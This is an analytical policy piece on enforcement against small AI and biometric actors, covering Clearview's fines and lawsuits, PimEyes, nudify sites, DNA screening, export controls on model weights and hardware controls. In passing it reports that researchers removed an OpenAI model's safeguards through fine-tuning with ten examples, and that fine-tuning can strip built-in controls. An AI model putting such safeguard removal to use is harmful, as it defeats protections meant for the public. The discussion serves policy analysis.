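France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for collecting their residents' faces in breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million on the same grounds in 2024 and issued four orders to end the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. France also imposed a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance, which had reached €5.2 million by May 2023, according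 to Biometric Update's *Clearview has a regulatory friend in Austria but a cold shoulder*. The fines and the French penalty total €95.7 million, in line with the "nearly 100 million euros" in Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of it, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) explains that Clearview can no longer appeal the Dutch decision because it didn't object to it.

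The fines came to about $112 million, roughly half of Clearview's value in January 2024, according to an estimate that an American court accepted. But the company appears to have no offices, assets or representative in the EU, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect a European administrative fine. When Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, nobody from Clearview came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator was trying to "name and shame" the company and did not expect payment.

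Experts told the same journalists that the EU manages to enforce its decisions against Google, Amazon and Meta, which have an established presence there. Enforcement depends more on presence than on size, but a small company can much more easily operate without a local presence. Clearview can collect pictures of Greeks without employing anyone in Greece. Its database more than tripled between March 2022, soon after the Italian fine, and September 2026.

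Regulators have therefore turned to people they can reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risk heavy penalties for using Clearview, and is investigating whether the company's directors are personally liable. Sweden had already fined its police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the app. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The managers could face prison if the complaint succeeds, particularly if they travel to Europe.

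### Four years of argument in Britain

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested a fine, noyb reports. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that the law also covers a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by somebody else, according to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). On this reading, the law can cover Clearview even if only its customers do the monitoring.

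The Court of Appeal listed Clearview's challenge for October 19 to 21, 2026, almost four and a half years after the Commissioner imposed the fine. The parties were still disputing whether the Commissioner had the power to impose it. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three questions before the court: whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments puts that work outside British law. This description comes from a brief by Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner, so Clearview might put its case differently. If the Commissioner wins, a lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified.

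An order to delete data may threaten Clearview more than the fine. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), the company argues that such an order could end its business. Its founder, Hoan Ton-That, has said that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French, so the company can't delete the data of French residents. The same would apply to British residents. This is a fair objection to deleting a whole country's faces at once, but a weak excuse for ignoring individual requests, since Clearview runs opt-out programmes in some American states.

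### What American courts could take from a small company

The most effective action so far came from Illinois, where the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview, an American company, under the state's biometric privacy law. Their settlement of May 2022 permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with that law, and requires an opt-out for Illinois residents. Clearview's customers once included private companies. Since the settlement at the latest, they have been only government agencies and their contractors, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a federal appeals court opinion (Hamilton, 2026). Clearview may have dropped some private customers earlier under pressure from the lawsuits.

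A separate class action, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face is in the database, shows a different problem, which is that a small company may be unable to pay damages. Illinois law provides damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Facebook could afford its $650 million settlement under this law, but Clearview's whole estimated value is $225 million. At the lower rate, that would cover one violation each against 225,000 people, less than 2% of the state's population. The retired judge who mediated the case said that Clearview could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions".

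The lawyers therefore agreed that class members would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million, if the company went public or somebody bought it. The official administering the settlement could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. The settlement placed no new limits on the business. Two objectors protested that victims would profit from the surveillance they had sued to stop. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that 23 state attorneys general had also opposed the deal.

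The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, threw out the Clearview settlement on July 13, 2026, because nobody had negotiated for the people who would receive the least. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, people in three other states five, and everyone else one. Judge Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with paying victims in equity or leaving Clearview's business model alone. He noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate, and said it was up to legislatures to decide whether to restrict such a business.

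A large company can usually compensate the people it harms, but a small one may cause more damage than the whole company is worth. Its victims must then choose between taking a share of its profits and bankrupting it. Bankruptcy would probably stop the company, but it could leave the victims with nothing, and a buyer might acquire the database.

### A government that fines and a government that buys

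American agencies kept buying from Clearview AI while European regulators were trying to collect their fines. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed its contract, worth up to $9.2 million, in September 2025 and initially committed $3.75 million. BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security* reports that Customs and Border Protection signed a one-year contract worth $225,000 in February 2026. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reports that the agency had placed two smaller orders in 2025. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* lists an $18,000 licence for the FBI and a $75,000 order from the Army, and adds that the Department of Homeland Security removed its face recognition directive from its website.

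Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that even the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it announced plans to buy six accounts for missing-person investigations. The sums US agencies pay Clearview are small for a government but not for a company that could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions. This income limits what the case can prove about small developers in general, because Europe's failure to stop Clearview is partly a failure to stop a supplier to the US government.

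### PimEyes and the ban on face scraping

PimEyes, the face search engine open to the public, has no comparable protector, but authorities still find it hard to act against. It began in Poland, and Solomon reports that it is now believed to be registered in Belize. A German state regulator opened proceedings against it in 2022, but the service was still running when the journalists examined it in 2025. PimEyes told them that it processes no biometric data and only compares images through "photo indexing". That is hard to believe, because the service is designed to find other pictures of the same face.

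The journalists also found cheaper rivals, some reachable through the anonymous Tor browser. These services often hide who runs them, charge in cryptocurrency and use offshore hosts, so a regulator would have trouble finding anyone to fine.

The EU's ban on untargeted face scraping has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Scrapers can no longer argue that they had a legitimate reason, but the ban gives Greek officials no new way to collect a fine from Clearview in New York. When noyb complained about Clearview eight months after the ban took effect, it relied on an older Austrian data protection law because that law carries criminal penalties. The ban may work better against a start-up in Paris or Berlin, where authorities can collect fines from its local bank account.

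### Nudify services and the companies they depend on

Nudify services, which turn photographs into fake nudes, are easier to replace than a face search engine because they don't need a collection of billions of pictures. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites. His office counted over 200 million visits to the sites in six months. By June 2025 ten had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. This was a good result for one city's lawyers, but a site that blocks Californians stays open to everyone else, and the office could not count the customers who switched to another site.

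The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such pictures. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The rule covers sites where users publish material, so it doesn't apply to a service that sends a fake nude only to the customer who ordered it. The Act therefore limits the spread of the pictures more than their production.

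Britain has gone further, announcing plans in December 2025 to outlaw the tools themselves and making it an offence in early 2026 to create such an image. In March 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states both backed adding a ban on such uses to the AI Act. A ban on tools lets police build a case against a developer without first finding a victim, but they still have to trace the developer.

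Pressure on intermediaries has sometimes worked faster. Civitai, the site where the Oxford researchers had counted 34,439 models of celebrities, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Cutting off the makers' income would have achieved little, because most had earned next to nothing, but the site needed to take card payments. Within about two months, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. Even if all of these were in the Oxford count, about 85% of the models in that count had not reappeared there, although people may have saved or shared them privately.

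Large suppliers have been slower to act against nudify sites. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 of these sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62. In January 2026 Apple removed 28 nudify apps after a watchdog group reported them.

xAI makes a useful comparison. After users of its chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people on a huge scale around the new year of 2026, several governments opened investigations, and the company restricted the feature within weeks. Governments knew whom to call. The episode also shows that a large developer can supply a harm usually associated with small ones, and do so to far more people at once.

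### Which levers reach a small actor

A chokepoint is a supplier or service that many actors depend on and that a regulator can reach. Regulating one affects only the actors who need it.

| Lever | Does it reach a small actor? | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Only before the copying | Platforms told Clearview to delete its pictures, and it kept them |
| Sites that host models | Yes, if the actor publishes there | Civitai removed models of real people, and thousands reappeared elsewhere |
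| Payment companies | Yes, if the actor or its host takes cards | Civitai changed its rules; some face search services take cryptocurrency |
| App stores | Yes, if the product is a phone app | Apple removed 28 apps; websites can continue |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Yes, if the actor rents from them | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites |
| Chip suppliers | Seldom | Many harmful uses need only a few chips, or old ones |
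| Customers | Yes, if they are organisations under the law | The Dutch regulator warned them; Sweden fined its police |
| DNA suppliers | Yes, if the actor must order DNA | Screening exists but has large gaps |
| Criminal law | Yes, if police can identify and arrest the person | noyb filed its complaint against Clearview's managers in 2025 |

DNA synthesis screening is unusual because it controls a physical material, which nobody can download as they can a model's weights. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. These checks apply whether the customer had help from a frontier model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

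Screening is uneven in practice. A US framework issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. President Trump ordered its revision in May 2025. In a test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that good screening should have stopped. These failures are easier to fix than a leaked model, because a supplier can improve its checks before the next order. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine can avoid the suppliers, so the machines' makers may need to check their customers too.

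### Export controls after the weights are out

A US order in June 2026 showed how much control a government has over a rented model. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. It argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

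One letter had cut off every small actor, hospital and school that rented these models, but no letter could cut off people who have already downloaded a model. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". For small actors, that mostly means acting before publication or controlling something that a copied file can't replace, such as the DNA a weapon-maker would have to order. However, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules written to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk.

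Some people want governments to ban the release of dangerous weights outright. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless models that fail them stay off the market. It quotes the opposing view, that a US ban would bind only law-abiding Americans while criminals downloaded the models abroad, and compares this to a familiar argument against gun control. The comparison is only partly fair, because weights can be sent over the internet and guns can't. But a few companies supply most of the models that people modify, so a ban that persuaded even some of them to hold back would reduce what small actors can get. A US ban could not bind Alibaba or Z.ai, which is a serious weakness now that the best open-weight models are Chinese.

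### Controlling the machines instead

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) opposes restricting the release of open-weight models and favours controlling the hardware that models run on. It argues that if people can't get open models and have no supervised alternative, they will turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and unapproved tools, where oversight is weaker. Poorer countries would lose most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so many governments can run a model themselves only if they can download it.

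Some of his evidence for this displacement is weak. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Employees who use a chatbot against company policy show that people evade rules, but not that limits on releasing weights would drive dangerous users underground. He also cites a ring that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but that is evidence that people evade hardware controls, the kind he prefers. His point that closed models have the same vulnerability is stronger. Researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20.

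Under Gomes's plan, chips would produce a verifiable record of what they run, and jobs without such a record would face limits on computing power. Software safeguards, legal liability and an international body somewhat like the nuclear inspectorate would support this. The plan could restrain a company renting thousands of chips, but Gomes concedes that free programs already let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see them. Puri's simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns would run on second-hand chips costing a few thousand dollars. People already own such chips, which have no device to report what they run.

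A similar gap limits proposals to supervise models while they run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models, and finds that the basic technology for 15 is already in commercial use. But Ansari rated them for large commercial providers, and he treats models on local hardware as a gap in coverage. He also notes that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model. Such supervision would help against the extortionist who rented Claude, but hardly at all against someone running a modified Qwen model at home.

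For small actors, then, it is better to regulate the release of weights than to control chips. A few identifiable companies decide whether to release weights, and the release happens once, whereas hardware controls must keep working on every machine for years. Gomes's objection about poorer countries is still a good reason to restrict only models that tests have shown to be dangerous and to leave the rest open.

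### The projects that nobody started

Enforcement records don't include people the law deterred. A programmer who dropped plans for a face search engine after reading about Facebook's settlement would leave no evidence for researchers to find. Some effects on small companies are visible, though. Hamilton notes that when new biometric privacy laws required it, Clearview extended its opt-out to other states or stopped doing business in them. PimEyes would have had less reason to register in Belize if European law had posed no threat.

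The record can also make enforcement look better than it is. Authorities mostly find developers who advertise, sell to the police or attract reporters, so those who keep their tools private would be neither fined nor counted. When a nudify site closes, its owner may open another under a new name, but a count of closures would still include the first as a success. Measuring deterrence would require comparing similar places with and without a law, before and after it took effect. Clearview's founders met eight years after Illinois passed its biometric law, but their case is weak evidence that such laws don't deter developers, because they were working in New York and scraping pictures from everywhere.
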